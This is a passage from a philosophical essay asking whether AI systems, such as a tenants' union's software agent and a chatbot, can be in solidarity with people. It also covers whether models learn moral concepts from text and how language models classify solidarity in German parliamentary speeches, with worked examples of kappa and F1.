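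The example does not quite fit a machine, though, because the imagined Bezos has a hidden motive and the machine may have none. The machine is closer to Paula, another of Sangiovanni's characters, who meets all four numbered conditions but does not identify with the movement she has joined. Sangiovanni doubts that she is in solidarity but concedes that her case may be indeterminate.

The agent comes closest to meeting the shared-goal condition. Sangiovanni describes two people who hold down a balloon by separate ropes to save a baby. If each treats the other as part of the background, like the wind, they have the same aim but are not acting together. The union's agent does more than adjust to what members happen to do. When someone's bus breaks down, it finds someone else to attend the hearing, because the plan calls for two people. Whether this amounts to intending to do its part depends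 on one's theory of intention, and Sangiovanni's account is compatible with several. The chatbot has no further part to play once it has given the tenant a list of steps.

Sangiovanni describes commitment as a lasting disposition, endorsed on reflection, to set aside narrow self-interest. If a program has no self-interest, it has nothing to set aside. Whether its disposition lasts also depends on whoever controls it, since the union could change the agent's instructions overnight. The requirement not to bypass anyone's will is easier to meet, because developers can design a system that neither threatens nor deceives members. But the chatbot's "I stand with you" may still fail this requirement if it leads the tenant to expect help that nobody will give.

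Sharing someone's fate means tying one's own to it, or taking on their bad luck as if it were one's own. Sangiovanni mentions the women in Iran who took off their headscarves in public after another woman had done so, as if to say that anyone who punished her must punish them too. Suppose the landlord offers one tenant a generous settlement if she drops out of the joint case. If she refuses, she shares the others' fate. The agent can advise her to refuse, and it can even apply a rule against separate deals. *Solidarity, Fate-Sharing, and Community* (Zhao, 2019) describes union rules of this kind, which forbid some members to bargain separately with the employer. But nobody offers the agent a separate deal that it would have to refuse.

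The agent's future does depend on the union's, because someone will switch the agent off if the union loses its cases and goes bankrupt. The union's photocopier depends on the union in the same way. Zhao distinguishes a voluntary commitment to undergo what others undergo from cases in which some mechanism merely links people's outcomes. The agent's dependence on the union is of the second kind.

Trust raises a similar difficulty. Sangiovanni defines it as reliance plus a stance towards the other person that makes it appropriate to feel let down. We rely on a key to open a door, but it makes no sense to resent the key when it sticks. The tenant can rely on the agent to file papers on time, but if it misses the deadline, the tenant has reason to feel betrayed by the union, which chose the software and should have checked it. The trust must also be mutual. The agent can plan on a member turning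 up, but it is not clear how the member's absence could let it down.

Many human helpers also fail these conditions. Sangiovanni rejects the one-sided notion of "solidarity with" because the helper and the people helped do not act together. He would call a donation after an earthquake humanitarian aid. Such aid can still do a lot of good, and support from a machine that fails his test might too.

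### Deference and obedience

In a reply to Sangiovanni in the same book, Kolers argues that solidarity doesn't have to be joint action between people who already identify with one another. His example comes from C. L. R. James's memoir of cricket in colonial Trinidad, where clubs divided players by colour and class. Maple, the club of the brown-skinned middle class, would have taken the batsman Wilton St. Hill, whose skin was light enough. St. Hill answered, "Yes, but they wouldn't want my brothers." James, who was darker but had the right connections, joined Maple and later thought the choice had delayed his political development for years.

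Kolers considers St. Hill's refusal itself an act of solidarity. Solidarity means taking a group's side and letting the group decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the supporter endorses the group rather than its goals. For example, heterosexual people who act in solidarity with the LGBTQ community support same-sex marriage because that community treats it as important, whether or not they would have chosen the goal themselves. The group need not offer the same support in return, but it must accept the supporter's. In Louisville in 2020, anyone planning a march to the square at the centre of the Black Lives Matter protests needed an accountability partner from the core group.

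On this account, the union's agent might seem an ideal ally. Human allies from more privileged groups often bring their own agenda, whereas the agent does what the members vote for, and the members accepted its help when they adopted it. The chatbot fits the account less well because it follows its developers' instructions and one user's requests, and no tenants' group has accepted its declaration of support.

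But Kolers also requires solidarity to be autonomous, which means the person must have been free not to join. St. Hill's decision was significant because Maple would have accepted him. A program that can only obey may help the union, but it has not deferred to it.

Language models complicate this because they refuse some requests. Suppose the agent would decline to forge a rent receipt even if the members voted for it. In one sense it could then do otherwise, but it would only be refusing a task, whereas St. Hill chose a side. The union selected the agent and wrote its instructions, and the same software would have drafted eviction notices if the landlord had bought it. To meet Kolers's condition, a system would have to be able to refuse to work for the union at all, and a union might reasonably prefer not to depend on such a system.

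Kolers thinks that solidarity must also be consequential, meaning that the choice has to affect how one's own life goes afterwards. A system that could choose its side but had nothing to lose therefore could not stand in solidarity with people. He points out that people in solidarity pledge to share the adversity itself, the burdens of the struggle and the consequences of losing it.

Sangiovanni agrees that outsiders should often defer, but he does not think deference defines solidarity. He distinguishes servility from deferring to people because they know a problem at first hand, or out of respect for what they have at stake. The agent can do something like defer to knowledge by treating tenants' reports about their building as more reliable than its own guesses. Respect is harder to attribute to it. Its general readiness to follow instructions looks more like servility, which Sangiovanni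 considers incompatible with solidarity between equals.

### Loyalty and obligation

Tommie Shelby, a philosopher who writes about Black solidarity, lists five requirements for solidarity, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: identification with the group, special concern, shared values or goals, loyalty and mutual trust. He calls them jointly sufficient for a solidarity strong enough to move people to collective action. Weaker forms may not need all five, so a machine's failure to identify with a group or trust its members would not rule out every kind of solidarity.

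The agent can show special concern, at least in its conduct. It can draft a member's papers before an outsider's and refuse to give members' details to the landlord, whereas the chatbot serves whoever is typing. It can also pursue the members' goals. Its loyalty is more doubtful, because we usually call people loyal when they stay despite having a reason to leave, and the agent has none. It will also stop serving the members as soon as someone with the password changes its settings.

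Philippe Van Parijs gives a less demanding account, in which I help you out of solidarity because you are "one of us" and "I could have been you". His examples include a traveller who returns another traveller's lost wallet. The account is broad enough to cover many ordinary favours, but it is still hard to apply to the chatbot. A neighbour two floors down can truthfully tell the tenant "it could have been me", but the chatbot can't, because it could not have lost a home.

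Sally Scholz holds that political solidarity opposes injustice or oppression and creates positive moral obligations among those who take part. On her view, white supremacists who help one another protest against racial integration are not in solidarity, because they have no real obligation to give such help. Sangiovanni, by contrast, thinks even mafiosi can be in solidarity, although their solidarity has no value.

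The tenants' union could meet Scholz's standard if the evictions are unjust, but it is unclear whether the agent can be one of the parties. If the agent loses the tenant's file, the union owes the tenant an apology and perhaps compensation, and it would be strange to say that the agent owed anything. If the agent were a party, the members would also have obligations to it. They have a duty to attend one another's hearings, but few people would say that they owe the agent a comparable sacrifice. To include the agent in Scholz's sense, one would have to show that it can owe things and be owed things, and the usefulness of its work does not show either.

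### Giving something up

As a girl, the French philosopher Simone Weil stopped eating sugar because soldiers at the front could not get any. Her sacrifice did not give anyone more sugar, and the soldiers did not know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a problem for Sangiovanni's view that solidarity requires acting together, since it seems plausible that she acted in solidarity on her own.

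Zhao explains cases of this kind through a commitment to sharing fates. The main example is a prisoner of war who secretly turns down early release, thinking that if his platoon mates cannot have their freedom, he will not have his. This commitment rests on what Zhao calls an attitude of community. Someone with this attitude focuses on what the members of a group have in common and treats the difference between self and other as unimportant for certain purposes. The attitude need not be mutual or involve a shared goal. Sangiovanni regards such cases as borderline and thinks we recognise them as solidarity only because they resemble joint action.

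On Zhao's account, the chatbot does not have to coordinate with the tenant, earn the tenant's trust or even tell the tenant what it is doing. It does have to give something up, and the obvious candidates are computing time, stored memories and continued operation. Suppose the tenant's electricity has been cut off, and the chatbot goes offline for a night in solidarity. The company loses some income and other users lose a source of help, but the chatbot loses nothing unless running matters to it.

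In one of Zhao's examples, from the television series *Black Mirror*, a man can have his mind uploaded when he dies and live on indefinitely, but he refuses because his daughter died before the technology existed. His refusal is moving because he gives up more life, which he presumably wanted. A program that accepts deletion has made a comparable sacrifice only if continuing to exist was good for it.

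Solidarity also requires the right motive. Zhao describes Marie, a young East German who watches from home as the Berlin Wall opens and sings along with the crowd standing on it. If she sings only because she enjoys singing along, she is not acting in solidarity. Likewise, a chatbot that went offline because its developers had scheduled a gesture would not be acting in solidarity, even if users found it touching.

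Private sacrifice is therefore the hardest kind of solidarity for a machine to imitate usefully. When the agent drafts court papers, the tenant benefits whatever is or isn't going on inside it. Weil's refusal to eat sugar had no such benefit, and was an act of solidarity only because of the hardship to her and her reason for accepting it.

### Comfort from a mortal author

The chatbot might offer the tenant another kind of company by describing what it is like to lose a home. In *Seeking Existential Solidarity in the Age of AI*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in November 2025, the philosopher Evan Selinger argues that AI, or at least anything like present AI, cannot provide "existential solidarity". He uses the term for the comfort of hearing from people who can speak to struggles we care about and who live in fragile, mortal bodies as we do.

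The main example is *Love's Work*, the memoir that the philosopher Gillian Rose wrote while she was dying of ovarian cancer. ChatGPT produced an aphorism about love that resembles her best lines. Selinger accepts that such words can seem true and that people find comfort in them. But Rose, unlike the chatbot, learned what she wrote from painful experience, which reassures her readers that somebody else found meaning in such pain.

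Fiction seems to be a counterexample because its characters do not exist. James Baldwin said that reading Dostoevsky and Dickens showed him that his torments connected him with everyone who had ever lived. Selinger replies that Baldwin identified with the authors rather than their characters. Dickens worked in a factory as a child while his parents were in a debtors' prison. He did not live through everything he wrote about, but Selinger argues that having a vulnerable body made him sensitive to other people's suffering and gave him a reason to write about it.

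The argument rests partly on its definition, since a chatbot cannot give existential solidarity if it must come from a mortal person. The important question is whether the tenant loses something that matters when the comfort comes from elsewhere, and Baldwin's remark suggests that some readers would. The claim about bodies is less secure, because Selinger takes it from Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, whose own argument depends more on a motive to help than on having a body.

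A chatbot learned its words from mortal people, some of whom presumably wrote after losing their homes. But the tenant cannot tell who they were, or whether any of them would recognise the result. The chatbot could instead find a published account by someone who was evicted and survived it. The tenant would then be reading a mortal author's words, and the chatbot would only have delivered them. Even then, the account may not be genuine, because people also invent experiences. Selinger mentions online influencers who plagiarise other people's stories.

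This kind of comfort also differs from solidarity as Sangiovanni and Kolers understand it. Rose died in 1995 and cannot share a present-day reader's fate or take their side. So even if a chatbot could meet Selinger's standard, it would not be standing with the tenant in the way the union members do.

### The welfare state as a counterexample

The benefits office is a harder case for the view that machines are incapable of solidarity. People call the welfare state an expression of solidarity, even though the official who approves the tenant's housing support may feel nothing and identify with nobody. If an indifferent official can carry out the solidarity of citizens, software presumably could too.

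Léon Bourgeois, prime minister of France in 1895–96, developed a theory of solidarity in this sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that people owe most of what they have to past generations and to everyone whose work sustains society now. He thought they should repay this debt through common institutions, including public education and insurance against unemployment, sickness and old age. Since the debt is between citizens and the institutions are a means of repaying it, a fully automatic payment can still discharge what citizens owe one another.

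Sangiovanni also separates solidarity from the institutions that may result from or express it. On this view, neither the official nor the payment software has to meet his conditions for solidarity, because the citizens are the ones in solidarity. The counterexample succeeds to the extent that an unfeeling machine can carry out solidarity that people have with one another.

This makes the case for solidarity much stronger for the union's agent than for the chatbot. When the agent files the tenant's papers at midnight, it acts for members who pay dues and have promised to support one another. The chatbot acts for a company with customers. Its "I stand with you" could be true in the same indirect way only if people at the company, or people the company represented, were prepared to do something for the tenant.

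Suppose that citizens stop caring what happens to one another, but the payments continue because nobody has repealed the law or switched off the software. The tenant still gets the rent money, which matters a great deal, but it would be odd to keep calling the payment an act of solidarity. Sangiovanni follows Kant in thinking that people can comply with justice whatever their attitudes, whereas solidarity depends on those attitudes. A program could give the tenant everything that justice requires, but whether the payment also expressed solidarity would depend on the citizens' attitudes.

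Taxpayers have to pay whether they care or not. Sangiovanni allows some coercion if the participants themselves want it as an assurance that others will not take advantage of them. Citizens who support both the benefits and the penalties for tax evasion might meet this condition. Kolers questions whether a whole welfare state could ever achieve the mutual identification and trust that Sangiovanni asks for. He also holds that formal corporate bodies do not need solidarity, because it is for people who are less closely integrated. If he is right, the counterexample relies on a loose use of the word "solidarity".

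The French sociologist Émile Durkheim gives a different reason for caution. In *The Division of Labor in Society* (1893), he distinguished the "mechanical" solidarity of societies whose members live and think alike from the "organic" solidarity of modern societies, whose members depend on one another's specialised work. He thought this dependence was not enough to hold a society together. People could lose their sense of contributing to the whole, feel exploited or have too little work. He thought the state was too remote to prevent this by itself. In a 1902 preface, he proposed professional bodies that would include both employers and workers, because people in regular contact become attached to the group they form.

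If Durkheim was right, an efficient payment system may do little to maintain the attachments that led people to set it up. This also matters when the union decides which jobs to give its agent. When the agent finds two members to attend each hearing, it brings together people who might never have met. If it attended by video link in their place, members wouldn't have to get up early, but after a few years they might not know one another well enough to care who was being evicted.

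Some acts of solidarity also have value regardless of their result. Sangiovanni imagines people who are certain to die at the hands of their oppressors and decide to die fighting together. He thinks their struggle has value because it expresses their commitment to one another, although it achieves nothing else. A hopeless eviction case is a much milder example. The agent's court papers are useful only if they might change the outcome or gain time. The two members who sit beside the tenant cannot change the ruling either, but they show their commitment by giving up a morning to be there.

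## Whether moral concepts and values can be learned from text

People learn words like "cruelty" and "solidarity" by hearing others use them and by being scolded, thanked and helped, often without reading a definition. In its initial training, a language model gets only text. What it can learn about these concepts from text depends partly on what the training rewards.

### The training objective

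During training, the model assigns a probability to each next token in a passage of real text. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it. Suppose a passage reads "He left the dog chained in the sun without water, which was cruel." If the model assigned "cruel" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the sum. If the probability was only 0.05, the word adds 3.0, and the algorithm changes the model more to reduce the error.

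The formula rewards the model for predicting that a writer will call this act cruel, and it contains no term for cruelty itself. Where writers disagree, the best prediction reproduces their disagreement. Suppose that 60 per cent of writers call a worker who crossed a picket line "disloyal" and 40 per cent say "sensible". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.98, even if the majority is right about the worker.

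Companies usually train chatbots further, for example on people's ratings of their replies. This favours some ways of using moral words over others.

### The case that text is enough

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that a model grasps morality before any of this further training. They regard values such as fairness as "social objects", which exist in a society's shared practices and have a history. A child learns from other people that effort deserves reward, and gradually connects this and other norms to the word "fair". When the child shouts "That's unfair!", the complaint draws on these connections.

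On this theory, a concept consists of its connections to the things it stands for and the things that stand for it. People make and dispute the connections of moral words largely in language, so written text contains many of them. A model that predicts this text well must have learned them. Pock and colleagues even think that having no body helps, because a body ties its owner to one point of view, while a society's concepts depend on what many people share.

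This argument depends largely on defining a concept as only a set of connections. Readers who think that grasping cruelty includes recoiling from it will not accept that definition. But researchers can test the theory's prediction that models trained on text should organise moral words roughly as people do.

The evidence so far mostly supports the view that models can learn moral concepts and values from text. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built a set of test scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality, and found that the models of the time had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict common moral judgements. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how more recent models internally represent "moral foundations", a psychological theory's term for basic kinds of moral concern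 such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models distinguished between these foundations in much the same way as text labelled by people does, and they learned to do so during their initial training on text. The paper calls the models' encoding "isomorphic to human judgment", which seems too strong, because a model could distinguish care from loyalty and still draw the boundary between them in a different place from most people.

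In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked each model to arrange 15 ethical terms along three dimensions. Some models sorted them from positive to negative, while others separated inner character from outward justice, or what is permitted from what is required. The answers varied enough to suggest that the models were not just repeating a standard scheme. When discussing morality, though, the models by default favoured the "individualizing" foundations, care and fairness, which do not include loyalty, the foundation that seems closest to solidarity. A chatbot might therefore represent solidarity quite well and still rarely mention it.

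### Rival uses and common mistakes

Sangiovanni would not call a donation to earthquake victims solidarity, but many other people would. A model trained on both kinds of text can learn both uses and pick up some clues about who prefers which. That is arguably the right way to represent a contested word, and human labellers also disagree about which texts express solidarity. But if the tenants' union has to decide whether a member who sent money and never attended a hearing has met the duty of solidarity, it can use the model to understand the disagreement but can't settle the question by counting the writers on each side.

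Pock and colleagues welcome this plurality. They say that further training "chisels away" moral systems the model already contains and leaves the trainers' values, so developers should argue openly for the values they choose. They also accept that the written record reflects an unjust society and that cultures with strong oral traditions are largely missing from it.

A related objection is that the most common use of a word may be wrong. A model trained only on writings from a period when most authors saw nothing cruel in beating schoolchildren would seldom predict "cruel" in descriptions of a beating. This would be correct as a prediction of how those authors wrote. But the philosopher Väyrynen points out in *Shapelessness in Context* that people who understand a word perfectly well can be mistaken about what it applies to.

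One reply is that the same writings would probably include a few reformers who called the beatings cruel and explained why. A model could learn those reasons too, so the objection applies to the most common use of "cruel" more than to text as a whole. But the training objective does not favor the reformers' use, so somebody has to supply that preference later.

Pock and colleagues imagine a model that describes "helping a friend spread fake news" as acceptable. They suggest that, before correcting it, researchers might treat the answer as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society. That evidence could be useful to a sociologist, but the answer would be less useful to someone who wanted advice. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give another reason not to rely on common judgements. People have limited time and attention, and a system that imitates their moral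 judgements may also copy these limits. Two people with the same values can also disagree because one considered more of the people affected and the other followed the consequences further. Counting opinions does not distinguish these disagreements from disagreements about values.

### Can an outsider apply "cruel"?

Calling an act cruel both describes it and condemns it. Philosophers call concepts like this "thick", and call concepts such as "good" and "wrong", which describe very little, "thin". "Solidarity" is often a thick concept too, although Sangiovanni does not always use it as praise. He allows, for example, that mafiosi can show it.

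In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell used thick concepts to argue against the view that such a word has a descriptive part, which settles what the word applies to, and a separate attitude attached to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out the argument with the word "chaste":

1. If the view were right, an outsider who had no grasp of the attitude could still learn to apply "chaste" correctly, including to new cases.
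2. No such outsider could do this.
3. So the view is wrong.

Bernard Williams agreed, and added that an anthropologist who studies people with unfamiliar values does not have to share them, but must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of their words. The word "cruel" illustrates the argument. Väyrynen quotes examples from the philosopher Margaret Little. A person can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt, or forgetting a friend when sending out party invitations, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel" or a similar one. Philosophers call this alleged lack of a common descriptive pattern shapelessness.

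A language model seems to closely resemble the outsider McDowell thought impossible. Suppose a landlord deliberately schedules noisy repairs for the week a tenant's child has exams. A chatbot can identify this as cruel and explain why, even if its training data did not include the same case and it does not care about the child. R. M. Hare, whose view McDowell was attacking, thought an outsider could do this by noticing how new cases resemble old ones.

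The model's success does not quite vindicate Hare, however, because the model is not really an outsider. Its training text is full of complaints, apologies, excuses and angry letters from people who use "cruel" to condemn. It learns the word alongside "heartless" and "how could you?", so it has had about as much contact with the word's evaluative use as text allows. It is therefore more like Williams's anthropologist, who understands what the locals condemn without having to join in. A fairer test of McDowell's second premise would remove every evaluation from the training text and then ask the model to pick out the cruel acts. That would be difficult, since even "teasing" suggests a judgement.

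There is also a general argument that the things a moral word applies to must share some descriptive pattern. Jackson and colleagues (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, stress how much people's moral judgements depend on descriptive information. We may think someone was wrong to break a promise, change our minds on learning that it saved a life, and change them back on learning that it led to many more deaths. According to *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), which defends a limited form of shapelessness, Jackson and colleagues object that words apply to things because of how those things are. This seems hard to reconcile with the things a moral word applies to having nothing descriptive in common.

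A language model that applied "cruel" well to new cases would seem to have learned such a pattern. But the pattern would be spread over a very large number of weights, and no person could learn the word from it. It would also be a pattern in what people call cruel, which may differ from what is cruel.

Väyrynen doubts that any of this is special to moral words. "Horse", "red" and "painful" are also hard to define in other terms. If that is right, a model's success with "cruel" shows that a learner can acquire a word from examples without a definition, as people do with "horse". That success does count against the idea that one has to share the condemnation to apply the word, but not against the more modest claim that one has to keep track of what the people who condemn care about.

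### What a model without a body misses

Currie distinguishes inferential competence, which connects words with other words, from referential competence, which connects words with things in the world. A person may know that "chlorophyll" and "photosynthesis" often appear together and still not know why leaves change colour. Currie thinks ChatGPT is in this position with nearly everything, and that it cannot understand equality because it cannot reason about relations.

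Currie's claim about reasoning is out of date. Currie writes mainly about GPT-4o, and current models handle relations far more complicated than "more beautiful than", one of Currie's examples. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a better description of what such networks learn. Because the networks have many layers, they can contain patterns of patterns, which work somewhat like categories and general rules.

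The point about reference is stronger. A model that has only been trained on text about cold has never acted on a prediction about the weather and had the result show that it was wrong. Chai and Railton emphasise that acting in the world lets a system compare what it predicted with what happened. This does not always require a body. They describe assistants in smart glasses that tell the wearer how to do a task and adjust their advice to the result. The union's software agent gets some feedback of this kind when it sends two members to a hearing and is informed that only one arrived.

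Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without some experience of pleasure and pain. The pain need not be of the same kind, since a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that someone can have the concept of sandpaper without touching any. A system that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain is like. Semler adds that people can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus. Having felt ordinary sadness also doesn't entitle someone to say that they understand depression.

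These examples show that moral understanding can go well beyond a person's own experience. But everyone in them has felt something, so they do not show that moral understanding is possible without any experience. Semler acknowledges this gap and argues that opponents must explain why a small amount of feeling would make such a difference.

Solidarity probably depends less on sensation than pain does. It involves relations, such as a shared cause and mutual obligation, which people describe at length. But while people publish statements of solidarity, they seldom record acts of it, such as sitting in a courtroom all morning to support someone. A model trained on text may therefore learn more about declaring solidarity than about practising it.

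### Knowing what is wrong and not caring

Suppose the landlord says, apparently sincerely, "It would be wrong to evict her," but feels no reluctance to do it. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always moves the person who makes it, at least a little, even if other motives are stronger. They would say the landlord is only reporting what other people call wrong, as if he had put the word in quotation marks. Externalists think he may be an amoralist, someone who knows that the eviction is wrong and does not care.

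A model with only its initial training can continue a sermon against greed or a swindler's sales pitch, depending on which it is given. It needs to represent greed to do either well. An internalist would conclude that the model makes no moral judgements, and an externalist could say that it makes them without caring. On both views, a model can learn a moral concept from text without acquiring the corresponding value.

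However, a chatbot further trained to refuse requests for help with cruel acts does behave differently when it classes an act as cruel. Whether this counts as motivation depends on whether motivation must involve feeling, which internalism alone does not settle.

Véliz compares machines with psychopaths, who can discuss moral arguments and report what others think is right, but have no moral convictions of their own. The comparison is a useful warning that fluent moral talk is weak evidence of caring. It fits badly in other ways, because psychopaths can feel pain and have desires, and often hurt people to get something they want, whereas a machine that feels nothing has no obvious reason to put itself first. Semler suggests that such a machine might have more desires about others' welfare than about its own, since it would get no pleasure from serving itself.

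Philosophers also disagree about what psychopaths show. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion is not enough for moral agency. Semler replies that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or that their problems with rational self-control may explain their conduct. Véliz also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. But this finding concerns people who vary in how much they feel, so it gives little support for conclusions about a system that has never felt anything.

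### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie gives to charity, keeps promises and insults people just as we do, but never feels guilt or compassion. The argument that neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents runs roughly as follows:

1. To act for a moral reason, one has to value something.
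2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Moral zombies and algorithms cannot feel.
4. So they cannot act for moral reasons, and are not moral agents.

For a system that feels nothing, Véliz says, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with numerical weights. A robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but it would do so because of an instruction, not because the person's arms ache. Véliz also describes algorithms that found customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by looking for people in poor areas who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithms could not consider whether this was wrong, or resign over it as an employee could.

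Véliz adds that people cannot persuade an algorithm with reasons and can only program it. This fairly described most software in 2021, but users now often change a chatbot's answer by giving it reasons. Whether the chatbot treats them as reasons is a separate question. Semler's test is whether a system notices the morally relevant facts, counts them for or against an action, and would have decided differently if the facts had been different. The test does not require feeling. Semler does not say that existing systems pass it, and excludes simple chatbots from moral agency.

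Véliz and functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, disagree mainly about the second premise. Véliz follows Hume in holding that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without passions. But many philosophers who now accept Hume's view define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action. In Semler's example, Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and she need not feel anything in particular. Véliz could answer that Thea wants the marker for the sake of something else, and that at least one of the goals it serves must feel worthwhile to her. Semler thinks even her desire to share her knowledge may involve no feeling. Neither of them proves whether an agent with no feelings at all could have desires.

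Véliz gives two answers to the objection that a machine which behaves exactly like a moral agent is one. The first is that programmers can give a machine only substitutes for morality. For example, a rule against making people cry will usually prevent suffering, but it would also forbid vaccinating children, and no list of exceptions will ever be complete. This is a good argument against handwritten rules. A language model learns from a vast number of cases, so it is less likely to get vaccination wrong, but it too learns a substitute for morality, namely what people write or rate highly.

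The second answer is that calling machines moral agents would let the people who build and use them escape blame. That is a serious practical concern, but it is not evidence about whether a machine can value anything. An employer can be responsible for harm even when the employee who caused it is a moral agent too.

### Interests, needs and values

Currie's list of what ChatGPT lacks includes emotions, beliefs and desires, interests, needs that anyone could meet, and values, whether personal, such as love for one's family, or general, such as freedom and peace. To show what is missing, Currie imagines Sarah, an environmental activist in California who has to choose between staying with her local group and leaving to study law. Sarah values this group and this stretch of coast, not just community in general, and she would lose something with either choice. Currie finds nothing that ChatGPT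 values in this particular way.

A functionalist can question whether all the items on the list belong together. People can value the survival of a forest they will never visit, so valuing something does not require having a personal interest in it. A system without needs might therefore still have values. Currie cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that really believing women are men's intellectual equals takes more than saying so, and includes not being surprised when a woman says something clever. This standard is demanding, but it concerns conduct and expectations across many situations, which researchers can partly test in a machine.

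Chai and Railton argue that AI agents can become safer by learning from their dealings with people only if the agents recognise harms and benefits to others and give these some weight in their decisions. A value in a machine might then be a weight of this kind. Suppose a letting agency's program scores each option by the landlord's gain minus *w* times the harm to the tenant. An immediate eviction brings a gain of 10 and a harm of 6, and a repayment plan brings a gain of 7 and a harm of 1. Eviction wins by 10 to 7 if *w* is 0, but the plan wins by 6 to 4 if *w* is 1, and the choice changes at *w* = 0.6.

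Véliz would call *w*, the weight the program gives the tenant's welfare, a number on a list. A functionalist could answer that the program treats that welfare as a reason if it gives it weight in every new case, and does so at the expense of its other goals. But the gain the program gives up belongs to the landlord, who can set *w* to zero at any time. The program would then recommend the eviction, and nothing in it would register the change as a loss.

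People also get their first values from outside, mostly from their parents, but a woman who grew up caring about her neighbours may refuse when her employer tells her to stop. Chai and Railton note that people still specify most of the goals of AI systems, although agency does not require this. A system that stayed concerned for the tenant after the landlord told it not to be would have a better claim to a value of its own, but the landlord would also have a good reason not to install it.

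## How well models recognise solidarity and empathy in text

Researchers can test how well a model has learned a moral concept even if the model doesn't care about anything. They usually have people label a set of texts, give the same texts to the model and compare the answers. This is difficult for solidarity and empathy because the people labelling the texts often disagree.

### Solidarity with migrants in the German parliament

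Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, tested 13 models on speeches about migrants. In their 2026 revision, they searched the parliamentary record from 1867 to June 2025 for 32 words such as "refugees", "foreigners" and "expellees". They found about 63,000 sentences and kept the three sentences before and after each as context.

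They count a passage as solidarity if the speaker shows a willingness to share resources with migrants, such as money, time or rights. They count it as anti-solidarity if the speaker wants to restrict or exclude migrants. Two more labels cover mixed passages and passages that take no stance. This is closer to "solidarity with" than to mutual solidarity, and Sangiovanni would probably not accept most of it as solidarity at all. Because the concept is contested, the researchers had to adopt somebody's theory. They chose Peter Thijssen's, which combines Durkheim's two kinds of solidarity with the philosopher Axel Honneth's work on recognition. Thijssen distinguishes four grounds on which people give or refuse support, and speakers in the debates used all of them:

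| Type | What the speaker appeals to | Solidarity | Anti-solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-based | Belonging | Immigrants who share the natives' way of life should not remain excluded as foreigners. | Mine owners should dismiss foreign workers while suitable Germans are unemployed. |
| Exchange-based | Contribution | An export economy needs qualified immigrants. | Immigration can fail, since many immigrants have no qualifications. |
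| Compassionate | Need | Resettlers are in an extreme situation, so measures to help them deserve support. | People who face no political persecution are abusing the right to asylum. |
| Empathic | Respect for difference | An immigration law should ask for integration, not assimilation. | Germany must prevent immigration from foreign cultures. |

The name of the last type, "empathic solidarity", is misleading, because this type requires respect for people who are different, but not shared feeling. In a later version of *Fine-Grained Detection of Solidarity for Women and Migrants* (2022), which used OpenAI's GPT-4, Kostikova, Paassen and colleagues found that the model sometimes treated empathic solidarity as ordinary empathy, even though the prompt contained the definition.

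### How far the annotators agreed

Student assistants labelled 2,184 of the passages by hand. Five of them worked on a first batch of 1,428, and four of them then labelled another 756, mostly from older debates. They had spent the first three months of the project revising the guidelines with the researchers, until their agreement stopped improving.

Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

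*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of passages on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 passages, and each labels 60 "solidarity" and 40 "other". They agree on 82. By chance, both would choose "solidarity" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time and "other" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.63.

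Subtracting chance agreement matters most for rare labels. If each annotator calls five of the 100 passages "empathic" and they never choose the same one, they still agree on 90 passages. But they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero.

The German annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 on the broad labels and 0.42 on the types in the first batch, and 0.47 and 0.37 on the older speeches. In their earlier study, Kostikova and colleagues found that annotators almost never confused solidarity with anti-solidarity. They disagreed mainly about whether a passage took a stance at all, whether it was mixed, and which type it belonged to.

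### GPT-5 against the annotators

To score the models, the researchers used macro-F1. For a single label, F1 combines precision, the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, with recall, the share of passages with that label that the model finds:

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In their final labels, the annotators marked 32 passages as empathic solidarity. If a model gave that label to 40 passages and was right about 16, its precision would be 0.4, its recall 0.5 and its F1 about 0.44. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so those 32 passages count as much as the 692 labelled compassionate solidarity.

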